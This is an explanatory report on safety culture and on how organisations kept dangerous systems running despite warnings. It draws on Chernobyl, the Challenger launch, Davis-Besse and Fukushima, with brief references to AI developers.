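# Safety culture and the risk that leaders protect a key system at the public's expense

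## What is safety culture, and when does an organisation put a system ahead of the public?

Safety culture is the set of shared habits, beliefs and priorities that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals. Nuclear engineers coined the term in the 1980s. It has since spread to aviation, the oil and chemical industries and, more recently, the study of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the interest comes from repeated cases in which an organisation learns that something it runs may harm people, but stopping it would seriously harm the organisation.

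A key system is a technical system on which an organisation's income, mission or standing depends, so that stopping it threatens the organisation. It may be a reactor, an aircraft, an accounting system or an AI model. A continuity decision is a choice to keep a system running, launch it or defend it after a credible warning that it may harm people. Many continuity decisions are sound, because warnings can be mistaken and people may badly need the system. It is hard to tell these from decisions in which leaders protect the system at the public's expense. The accident that gave rise to the term "safety culture" is a good first case, partly because the experts who coined the term at first misjudged the accident.

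### Chernobyl and the origin of the term

On 26 April 1986, the reactor in Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Staff were testing whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply stopped could power the station's equipment until diesel generators took over. That August, Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), summarised it in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. INSAG identified the "human element" as the root cause. It said operators had broken rules, switched off safety systems and pulled out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow or stop the chain reaction. It recommended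 better training, audits against complacency and a "nuclear safety culture".

The phrase therefore began as a remedy for careless operators, and INSAG-1 did not define it. Five years later, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, formally defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in both organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG-4 divided safety culture into a framework, for which managers are responsible, and the attitude of the staff who work within it. This put much more of the responsibility on the people at the top. INSAG-4 says an operating company should tell all its staff that safety comes first, "overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules". Such pressure from schedules, budgets, customers or rivals is called production pressure.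 INSAG expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so INSAG-4 ends with pages of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

### What the institutions knew

The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, re-examined the accident using information that the Soviet delegation had not supplied in 1986. Some of the supposed violations had broken no rules. For instance, no rule had forbidden running the reactor at very low power, and the chief engineer had authorised disconnecting the emergency cooling system, as local procedures allowed. INSAG still called critical actions of the operators "most ill judged", above all their decision to change the test plan on the spot, when the reactor was in a state nobody had analysed. INSAG did not retract INSAG-1, but it moved the emphasis to the reactor's design and to a regulatory regime too weak to resist "pressures for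 production".

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons, so when more of it turned to steam, the reaction could speed up, producing more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient.

The control rods also added to the danger. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when operators raised the rod fully, 1.25 metres of water stood beneath the graphite. Lowering the rod replaced this water with graphite, which is a weaker absorber. An emergency shutdown that started with the rods fully raised could therefore briefly increase power in the lower part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. INSAG thought this effect was probably decisive at Chernobyl, though it conceded that nobody may ever know for certain.

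Soviet engineers had found the rod effect more than two years earlier. It appeared in late 1983 during the start-up of a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and also at Chernobyl Unit 4, according to a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, whose 1991 report the IAEA printed as an annex. In December 1983 the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific manager, warned in a letter that triggering the emergency system at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants that he planned to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but he never imposed the limit. The Kurchatov Institute had also called for a faster shutdown system in 1976, after an accident at the Leningrad station, but the industry installed one only after Chernobyl. Within a month and a half of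 the explosion, the authorities had announced the main technical fixes, several of which engineers had proposed years before.

Production pressure helps explain why nobody had acted. Shteynberg's commission found that it had shaped the design itself. The large void coefficient resulted from trying to get more energy out of each load of fuel. Because an RBMK station fed so much of the local grid, the designers had also built the emergency system to lower power in a controlled way in most accidents, and to drop all the rods only if the plant lost its power supply completely. Pay added to the pressure. The government's investigator told the Soviet leadership that Chernobyl's director drew double salary for meeting the electricity quota and that his staff's pay also depended on output, according to the CPSU Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), a working record of its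 July meeting on the accident.

Another part of the explanation, besides greed for output, is that many in the industry believed the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never arise. This belief fits what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, in which a departure from safe practice comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed. Shteynberg's commission contradicts itself about what the designers knew. It writes in one passage that they were "well aware of the possible dangerous consequences" of the reactor's characteristics, but supposes in another that they "did not understand that they could lead to a disaster".

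*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, argues that people knew of the hazards behind Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger well beforehand, but that social, political and economic factors kept organisations from acting. This is about half right for Chernobyl. Specialists knew of the reactor's defect, but it is doubtful that they grasped its scale, and the operators knew nothing of it. Kroll and colleagues also advise generally assuming that people who run such systems act in good faith on the information they have. A disaster and an earlier written warning are not enough to justify accusing an organisation of wrong priorities.

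### A test for the wrong priority

Continued operation counts as the wrong priority when three things are true together:

1. Leaders had a warning that was credible by their own rules.
2. They could have stopped the system.
3. They went on for the sake of the system's survival, and not because the public needed it.

Judging a warning by the organisation's own rules guards against hindsight. Soviet regulations from 1974 set an unusually clear standard. If a rise in an RBMK's power could cause a further rise under any operating conditions, the designers had to prove explicitly that the reactor was still safe, so the burden of proof lay with those who called it safe. Shteynberg's commission found that the designers had never supplied this proof for full power or any lower level. The warning of 1983 was therefore credible by Soviet standards, whatever individual engineers thought of it. Stopping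 the reactors was possible, and so was the much cheaper step of limiting rod withdrawal.

The reason for keeping a system running is usually the hardest part to judge, because stopping can also hurt people. Shutting down a power station may leave hospitals, heating and water pumps without electricity. A small example comes from the night of the accident, when Unit 3, in the same building as the burning Unit 4, kept running for about three and a half hours, until firefighters had put out the fire. The IAEA's advisers suggested that this might have been deliberate, because the firefighters may have needed its electricity or water.

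The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, faced the same difficulty on a national scale on 3 July 1986. By then the government's commission of inquiry had told it that RBMKs were "potentially dangerous", and had described how the control rods could speed up the reaction as they entered the core. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1986), written by an aide to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, records some of the argument. Someone asked Gennady Shasharin, the deputy energy minister, whether he had known before the accident that the reactor was unreliable. He answered yes, "but you will not find it in the papers". Alexander Meshkov, from the ministry behind the design, insisted that the reactor was safe if staff obeyed the rules. When Gorbachev accused him of defending his parochial reputation, Meshkov replied that he was defending the nuclear energy industry,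 which was the wrong reason to defend the reactor.

Shasharin thought that the oldest units at several stations would have to close. Gorbachev called the idea "not serious". The commission planned to start no new RBMK stations, finish six units already under construction, and keep the existing ones running with more absorbers in the core and stricter rules. This was a decision to keep the system running, made knowing the facts, but it does not clearly fail the test. About 40% of Soviet nuclear stations used this type of reactor, and the commission warned that even building fewer of them would require more power from gas, coal and hydroelectric plants. The modifications also made the reactors less dangerous. Chernyaev records that, near the end, Gorbachev asked the right question, whether it was more dangerous to keep using nuclear stations or to shut them down, but left it for further study.

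The defence of the reactor abroad is harder to excuse. Less than eight weeks after that meeting, the Soviet delegation in Vienna left the rod effect out of its account. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at an IAEA conference in 1987. The delegation also said that no earlier event counted as a precursor, although the energy minister had reminded the Politburo in July of accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and Chernobyl in 1982, and had admitted that nobody studied either. INSAG allowed at the time that the Soviet side might use the word "precursor" differently. The need for electricity could justify running the reactors, but it could hardly justify keeping their main defect from the foreign experts who had come to learn from the accident. Gorbachev himself had argued for full openness in July.

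### Why an operator carries on when stopping would be better

Even without bad motives, an operator can reach the wrong answer by weighing only its own costs, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company learns that its plant has a dangerous fault. Stopping for repairs would cost the company 50 million and its customers another 30 million. If the plant keeps running until the next planned shutdown, there is a 1% chance of an accident that would do 20 billion of harm, so the expected harm is 200 million. Stopping is clearly right for everyone taken together, since it would cost only 80 million.

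Now suppose the company bears only a tenth of the harm, and neighbours, taxpayers and insurers bear the rest. Its own expected loss from carrying on is 20 million, against 50 million for stopping, so it carries on. It would stop only if it bore more than a quarter of the harm, because a quarter of the expected 200 million is 50 million.

In general, let *K* be the operator's cost of stopping, *U* the users' cost, *p* the probability of an accident, *H* the harm it would do and *s* the share of that harm that the operator bears. The operator carries on, although everyone together would be better off if it stopped, whenever

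*K* + *U* < *p* × *H* < *K* / *s*

The left inequality holds when the expected harm exceeds the whole cost of stopping, and the right one holds when the operator's share of that harm, *s* × *p* × *H*, is below its own cost of stopping. In the example, the three terms are 80, 200 and 500 million. With those costs, the company makes the wrong choice across a wide range of accident probabilities, from 0.4% to 2.5%.

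Raising *s* narrows the range, and legal liability is one way to raise it. But an operator that is liable for accidents and not for outages can stop too readily, because it ignores the 30 million that stopping costs its customers. Suppose it bears all the harm from an accident, and the chance of an accident is 0.3%. The expected harm is then 60 million. Stopping costs the company 50 million, so it stops and saves itself 10 million, even though stopping costs everyone together 80 million.

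The inequality also assumes that the probability is known, but in practice people dispute it. The plant should stop at 1% and run at 0.3%, yet honest engineers might find either figure defensible, and the estimate often comes from the organisation that stands to lose 50 million. The inequality omits reputation and conscience. An accident can ruin a company far beyond its legal bill, but stopping the plant can look like an admission that earlier assurances were false. Some managers refuse to put other people at risk, whatever their own share of the cost. Finally, the model assumes that somebody does the calculation. According to Shteynberg's commission in the IAEA volume, the RBMK's designers knew that the reactor could become unstable but never worked out the possible consequences.

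## How do competent organisations come to keep a dangerous system running?

NASA examined the space shuttle's boosters far more carefully than the Soviet designers had examined their reactor. It kept flying the shuttle while its engineers measured the damage after each flight, calculated safety margins and reviewed the results before the next one. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle Challenger's two solid-fuel boosters, causing the shuttle to break apart 73 seconds after lift-off and killing all seven people on board.

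### How damage came to seem acceptable

Each booster consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty shielded the rings from hot gas. Neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected the gas to touch the rings. But in a pressure test in 1977 the joint opened under load, although the designers had expected it to tighten. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Marshall engineers repeated the objection in memos in 1978 and 1979. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found no reply to either memo.

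Gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, eroding it by 0.053 inches. A year later Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed. It reclassified the joint as a part without a reliable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup, but in March 1983 headquarters waived the rule for this joint. Two NASA managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let the next shuttle fly, which it did within a week. The official who signed the waiver denied that it was connected to the flight.

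After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. This 0.005-inch margin became the argument for continuing, and Marshall recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", although the original standard had allowed no erosion at all. In 1985 engineers found that a backup ring had eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row.

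Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), used NASA's own records back to 1977 to explain why continuing to fly the shuttle, which looks reckless from outside, looked reasonable from inside. Most flights came back with undamaged boosters. When damage appeared, engineers found a cause peculiar to that flight and fixed it, and the next flights had no damage. Each time, they first treated the damage as a new danger and then, after analysis, as something the boosters could tolerate, and nobody ever had to decide whether to accept all of it at once.

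*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's ideas to AI companies, calls this pattern false assurance from prior success and describes the inference from past survival to safety as logically invalid. That is slightly too strong, because safe flights are evidence of safety, though weak evidence. By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a run of 24 safe ones would still occur about 38% of the time. A safe record in mild weather also shows very little about a launch in the cold.

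### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest joint on any earlier flight, in January 1985, was at 53°F (12°C), and gas blew past its O-rings. Cold stiffens rubber, so an O-ring takes longer to fill the gap in the joint. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had already warned his managers that without urgent work on the joint "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight".

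On the evening of 27 January, 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida joined a conference call. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had flown 24 times without any rule on joint temperature, and argued that the shuttle might not fly until April under the rule Thiokol now proposed. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching.

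Lund told the Presidential Commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which Thiokol could not do. In every earlier review, Thiokol had needed to show that the booster was ready. Lund said he noticed the reversal only days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have met this burden of proof. Five of Challenger's six joints of this kind held even in the cold.

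The engineers also had better evidence than they used. The discussion focused on two flights, a cold one in January 1985 and one at 75°F the following October. Gas had leaked on both, so temperature seemed not to matter. This comparison left out all the flights without damage. In the commission's full table, all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had heat damage or leaks in the joints between segments. Among the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered, only three did. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. Vaughan thinks a chart of all the flights would have stopped the launch, but nobody drew one until after the accident.

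Production pressure is part of the reason. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress that frequent flights would largely pay for it, and Vaughan found that engineers had come to care about the schedule as much as managers did. Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline that night so that NASA could decide before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. They divided the charts among themselves and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found mistakes. The hurry therefore weakened their warning before anyone had considered it. It is harder to tell whether pressure also changed the managers' minds. Boisjoly felt that it had, but Mason testified that NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

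The people with the authority to stop the launch did not know about the argument. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the seals, which he considered a settled matter for his own level of management. Aldrich had not heard of the six waivers either. Vaughan attributes such gaps to structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines keep information from those who decide. She stresses that Mulloy followed NASA's rules. Distance between sites also kept people uninformed. Because the line was muted during Thiokol's private discussion, nobody at NASA learned that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites expected the launch to be stopped.

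Organisational structure seems a weaker excuse for the telephone call. NASA's rules may not have required Mulloy to tell Aldrich about the seals, but they allowed him to. Donald Kutyna, an air force general on the commission, told Mulloy that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

### What Rasmussen, Perrow and Staw add

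Vaughan's explanation relies heavily on the culture of one agency. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a mechanism that needs no shared culture. He pictured an organisation as a point moving in a space with three edges: bankruptcy, more work than staff can bear, and accident. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both tend to move the point towards the accident edge. Day to day, the movement looks random because people are always trying small variations, but those that save money or effort tend to stay.

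Safeguards can hide this drift. In a system with several layers of protection, breaching one has no visible effect, so nobody learns how much protection is left. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for its cargo, passengers, timetable and crew had each been trying to save time or money in their own area, and none could see the combined effect. Rasmussen thought that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, some other mistake would very likely have caused an accident later. He recommended making the limit of safe operation visible and letting people practise near it. He argued that campaigns for safety culture help only while somebody keeps pushing, because the pressure to save never stops. His model fits the years of O-ring erosion well, but it fits the teleconference less well because the engineers there pointed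 to a limit and the managers disputed where it was.

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow focused on accidents that good management could not prevent. He classified systems by their complexity (how far their parts interact in unexpected ways) and their coupling (how quickly one failure sets off others). A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow considered accidents there inevitable, or "normal", even if rare.

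According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow also argued that extra safeguards can create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. The shuttle's boosters seem to be an example. Technicians pumped air between the O-rings to check that they sealed, and over the years NASA raised the pressure. Engineers at both Marshall and Thiokol came to suspect that the air was blowing holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. The trend is clearest in the boosters' nozzle joints, where the seals showed heat or damage on one of seven recovered flights after tests at 50 pounds per square inch, five of eight at 100 pounds, and seven of eight at 200 pounds. Marshall's managers took the high-pressure check as a reason to believe that they could fly safely with eroded rings. But Perrow's theory explains little about the launch decision itself, since engineers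 had foreseen the failure that occurred.

The people who approved a system are often the last to give up on it, and neither drift nor complexity explains why. The psychologist Barry Staw studied this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment where business students played managers dividing research money between parts of a company. They gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen to back it themselves. Staw called this escalation of commitment, and thought people were trying to justify their first choice.

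Mulloy fits this pattern, because a temperature limit would have cast doubt on flights for which he had waived the constraint. Boisjoly, who had also accepted flying with imperfect seals in normal conditions, does not fit it, because he argued harder than almost anyone against this launch. Past commitment evidently doesn't determine what a person will do, but it is a good reason to let someone other than the original approver decide whether to continue.

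### Did the managers know?

These theories mostly describe people who believe their system is safe enough. After the accident, many people assumed that NASA's managers had known the system was unsafe. This assumption follows what the scholars Robert Kagan and John Scholz called the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh harm and penalties against the benefit of continuing, and continue when the benefit is greater.

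Vaughan started from much the same assumption. In *Risk in the rules*, she told Times Higher Education that she had expected to find broken safety rules, but realised about halfway through a year of reading testimony that she had "made a tremendous mistake". The actions she had thought were violations followed NASA's procedures. She concluded that the disaster resulted from mistake, not misconduct.

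This finding is weaker than it sounds, because NASA's procedures allowed managers to waive its safety requirements. People could follow these rules without having good grounds for thinking the launch safe, so their compliance shows only that they didn't defy the organisation. Critics of Vaughan also point out that calling a risk "acceptable" does not justify taking it when there is a safer option, which in this case was to wait for a warmer day.

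The best-known evidence for the amoral calculator comes from the carmaker Ford. In an internal memo, Ford valued a human life at $200,000 and calculated that correcting a dangerous fault in the Pinto, a small car, would cost far more than the accidents. Vaughan suggests that even this may have seemed like ordinary business to the people involved. Similarly, she argues that executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment knew they were breaking the law but were following the norms of their industry. If so, people can regard a practice as normal and still know that it is illegal or harmful, so the two views are not quite opposites. There is little other evidence for the amoral calculator. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

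Documents from before an accident are better evidence than later testimony of whether managers sincerely believed the system was safe or knowingly accepted the danger, since afterwards everyone has a reason to claim sincere belief. A memo that puts a monetary value on the expected deaths suggests calculation. So does a private assessment much worse than the public one, such as the assessment the Soviet deputy energy minister gave the Politburo. Sincere belief is more likely if managers shared the risk themselves, or if they had stopped operations after earlier warnings.

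The strongest evidence that Challenger's managers sincerely believed the launch was safe may be how much NASA stood to lose. The crew included a schoolteacher, whose flight was partly meant to promote the programme. A manager coldly weighing a short delay against a substantial chance of killing her would surely have waited. But people can sincerely believe something that is also convenient for them. Boisjoly testified that he and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how cold affected the O-rings. On the call the night before launch, others asked him for numbers he had never been able to obtain.

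The answer matters because the remedy depends on the cause. Take the invented plant from the previous section, where stopping costs the company 50 million and an accident would do 20 billion of harm. Suppose the law makes the company pay for all of that harm. If managers put the chance of an accident at 1%, they expect to lose 200 million by carrying on, so they stop. But if they sincerely put it at one in 100,000, they expect to lose only 200,000, and they would carry on even if the penalty were doubled.

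Vaughan proposes changing what managers like these know and the pressures they face. Regulators would visit often enough to notice what insiders no longer see, reporting systems would carry bad news upwards, and the law would protect people who raise alarms. Regulators could also require leaders to match their goals to their resources. Vaughan would keep punishment to hold people to account, but she points out that it leaves the next manager in the same position, and that fines can add to the financial pressure that caused the trouble. She may underrate how penalties give managers a reason to check a comfortable belief. A regulator that cannot tell which kind of manager it is dealing with has good reason to combine penalties with the changes Vaughan proposes.

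### Judging drift from disasters alone

Investigators mostly study organisations after a disaster, which seriously weakens all this evidence. Suppose 1,000 organisations run dangerous systems and 300 of them drift. Three of those 300 have a disaster, and none of the other 700 do. Investigators will find drift behind every disaster, even though 99% of the organisations that drifted had none. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases establish how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. The engineers at the teleconference made a similar mistake by comparing only flights with damage.

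Hindsight makes the problem worse, because an investigator who knows which of the shuttle's about 60 million parts failed can easily pick out the memo that mattered. To judge the managers fairly, one would also need to know how many equally alarming memos were not followed by an accident. Vaughan reduced the bias by following the records forward from 1977 instead of backward from the accident, but a single case still cannot supply a failure rate. Drift can also stop by itself. *Going Solid*, a later paper on hospitals by Cook and Rasmussen, describes conditions in which an organisation's position stays stable.

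Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, instead looked for organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Later researchers, notably Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, described the habits that these high-reliability organisations share. Staff treat a small fault as a possible sign of trouble in the whole system, whereas NASA looked for a separate cause each time. In a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank. At Thiokol, managers overruled the engineers who knew most about the problem.

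This work shows that complex, hazardous operations can run safely for long periods, but not that the habits are what kept them safe. The Berkeley group chose its cases for their success, much as accident investigators choose theirs for failure, so nobody knows how many organisations had the same habits and failed anyway. Perrow thought that air traffic control had become safer partly because better technology and organisation had made it simpler and less tightly coupled.

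A good safety record can also mislead. Roberts suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. An aircraft carrier can log enough landings to meet that test, but 24 shuttle flights were far too few. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found a long series of near misses involving American nuclear weapons, even though there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion.

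Aircraft carriers and air traffic control also have an advantage that has little to do with culture. An officer can wave off a landing, and a controller can hold an aircraft on the ground, with a delay of only minutes. Their staff practise stopping every day, and stopping rarely threatens the organisation.

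## Why did regulated reactors and aircraft keep operating after warnings?

Shutting down a nuclear plant or grounding a fleet of airliners costs the owner far more than delaying one landing, so governments give a regulator the power to order a stop instead of leaving the decision to the owner alone. Regulators still let dangerous systems operate in three cases: an Ohio nuclear plant in 2001, Fukushima in the years before 2011, and the Boeing 737 MAX in the months between two crashes.

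### Davis-Besse and the shutdown order nobody issued

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant stands on Lake Erie, about 20 miles from Toledo. Its reactor vessel has a steel lid 6 inches thick, and 69 tubes called nozzles pass through the lid, most of them to guide the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel, so a thin stainless-steel lining protects the inside of the lid. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles rather than along them. If such a crack went all the way around, the water pressure could shoot the nozzle out, and the reactor would lose coolant through the hole.

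On 3 August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a bulletin to all 69 plants with this general type of reactor. It asked the 12 most at risk either to shut down and inspect their nozzles by 31 December or to justify waiting. By November, ten had done the inspection or agreed to do it. An eleventh, D.C. Cook in Michigan, got 19 extra days because it had already been shut for part of the year. Only FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, still wanted to wait until its planned refuelling on 30 March 2002.

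NRC staff had a strong case when they drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant. All six of the plant's sister reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. FirstEnergy's own analysis suggested that between one and nine nozzles were leaking at Davis-Besse, while its licence allowed no leaks. On 16 November the NRC's director of reactor regulation wrote that running past December without an inspection was "unacceptable". The agency's lawyers had no objection, and the draft reached the commissioners on 21 November.

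FirstEnergy argued that it would have to pay for two shutdowns within a few months, that northwestern Ohio might run short of electricity in winter, and that inspectors would receive a higher dose of radiation. Equipment was also scarce, and one NRC engineer thought the country had only two sets. On 27 November a senior NRC manager telephoned the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, told him about the draft order, and asked if the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The company sent a list that afternoon, offering to shut the reactor down by 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then (598°F instead of 605°F), and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official later called such measures "window dressing".

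The next day, between 12 and 16 NRC staff met to decide. Nobody kept a record, so the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002) reconstructed the meeting from interviews in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*. In the first vote, three people wanted to issue the order. For the second, their manager asked whether anyone expected a nozzle to fly out, or another serious event, before 16 February. Nobody did, and the NRC accepted the company's offer.

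The second vote shifted the burden of proof, much as the Challenger teleconference had. According to the draft order, FirstEnergy had not shown that the plant was safe. After the vote, the staff had to show that an accident would happen within 11 weeks, which none of them could honestly predict.

The Davis-Besse reactor shut down on 16 February 2002. Workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from its lid and found a hole the size of a pineapple. Acid from a cracked nozzle had eaten through all 6 inches of steel, probably over several years. Only the lining, about a third of an inch thick, still held back the reactor's water. The lining wasn't designed to bear the pressure and had started to bulge. The plant stayed shut for two years.

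### Was the NRC's decision reasonable?

The staff were right about the danger they had studied. The inspection found 24 cracks, and only one of them, a small one, ran around a nozzle. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, stressed this in a reply for all the commissioners. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody at the agency had known about.

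This is a fair defence of the people who voted, but a weaker one of the agency. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced what the NRC could have known. Two American plants had found serious acid corrosion on their reactor lids in 1987. France was worried enough about cracked nozzles to require thorough inspections at every refuelling, and its plants were replacing lids. While the hole was probably growing, the NRC rated FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected it less.

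The NRC's risk estimate left out corrosion. It put the added chance of damage to the reactor core at about 1 in 18,500 a year, or roughly 1 in 200,000 for the extra seven weeks. The yearly figure was more than five times the level above which the agency would normally refuse to change a plant's licence. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere. The NRC's later risk analysis (2004) put the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery at 6 in 1,000, and the agency kept that figure in its *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005). The later estimate is far higher, though the two are not fully comparable because the later one also covers defects in pumps and a drainage sump that were found only after the shutdown.

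How much FirstEnergy's finances influenced the decision is still disputed. The Inspector General concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. Reducing unnecessary costs for plant owners was one of the NRC's official goals, and the director said he considered the business case as long as safety was maintained. Meserve replied that cost had been considered only after the experts agreed there was no significant safety concern. George Mulley, one of the officials behind the inquiry, then told the trade magazine ENR that the inquiry had never accused the staff of sacrificing public safety. GAO looked for records that would settle the matter but found none.

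A different finding by the Inspector General seems to have better support. Many NRC staff said they would not act against a plant without absolute proof that it had broken a rule, although the law let them act if they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the proof was inside the reactor, which inspectors could examine only after it had shut down. Meserve denied that the NRC applied such a standard. The NRC may not have needed an order to shut the plant down. The subsidiary's president told the inquiry that he had promised to shut down before the end of the year if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough. The director confirmed the promise.

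Some of the information that persuaded the NRC was also false. In 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million, according to the Department of Justice's *FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The subsidiary admitted the government could prove that its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor with lying about past inspections, including by claiming to have examined parts of the lid that nobody could see. Juries later convicted two of the men and acquitted the third. For more than a decade FirstEnergy had put off alterations that would have let inspectors see the lid properly, mainly because of the cost.

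By the test in this report's first section, FirstEnergy had a credible warning and could have stopped. The need for winter electricity was a public reason to keep running, but the company's false statements make it hard to believe this was its main reason. The NRC's failure looks more like a bad way of deciding than a wrong priority, since it got the plant to stop six weeks before the owner wanted to.

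### TEPCO and the tsunami estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had almost three years to act on its warning. Four of the six reactors at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and the plant's defences were designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2002 a government panel of earthquake scientists said that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the trench offshore. The panel estimated the chance of one starting in any given stretch, such as the one facing Fukushima, at about 6% in 30 years.

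In June 2008, TEPCO's engineers told Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, that they had calculated such a tsunami would reach 15.7 metres at the plant. A sea wall would have taken about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen. Muto instead had the company ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review how operators should calculate tsunamis. TEPCO took no specific measures in the meantime, and its board did not discuss the result, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), a news report published a few months after the accident. Muto has always maintained that he wanted experts to check a doubtful number, and that he never shelved it.

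Japan's industry minister could have ordered the Fukushima Daiichi plant to meet safety standards or suspend operation. The nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the minister's own ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2009 the plant's operator, TEPCO, told NISA that a calculation based on a tsunami in the year 869 gave a height of 8 to 9 metres. NISA did not order any new defences. TEPCO did not give NISA its higher estimate of 15.7 metres until 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami of about that height over the site. The water knocked out the plant's power and cooling, three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

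Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission, known as NAIIC, which reported in July 2012. According to Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators*, the commission concluded that the disaster could and should have been avoided, and blamed long-standing collusion between regulators and industry. NAIIC found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. TEPCO had also quietly postponed a full review of the plant's earthquake safety until 2016, and NISA had allowed the delay.

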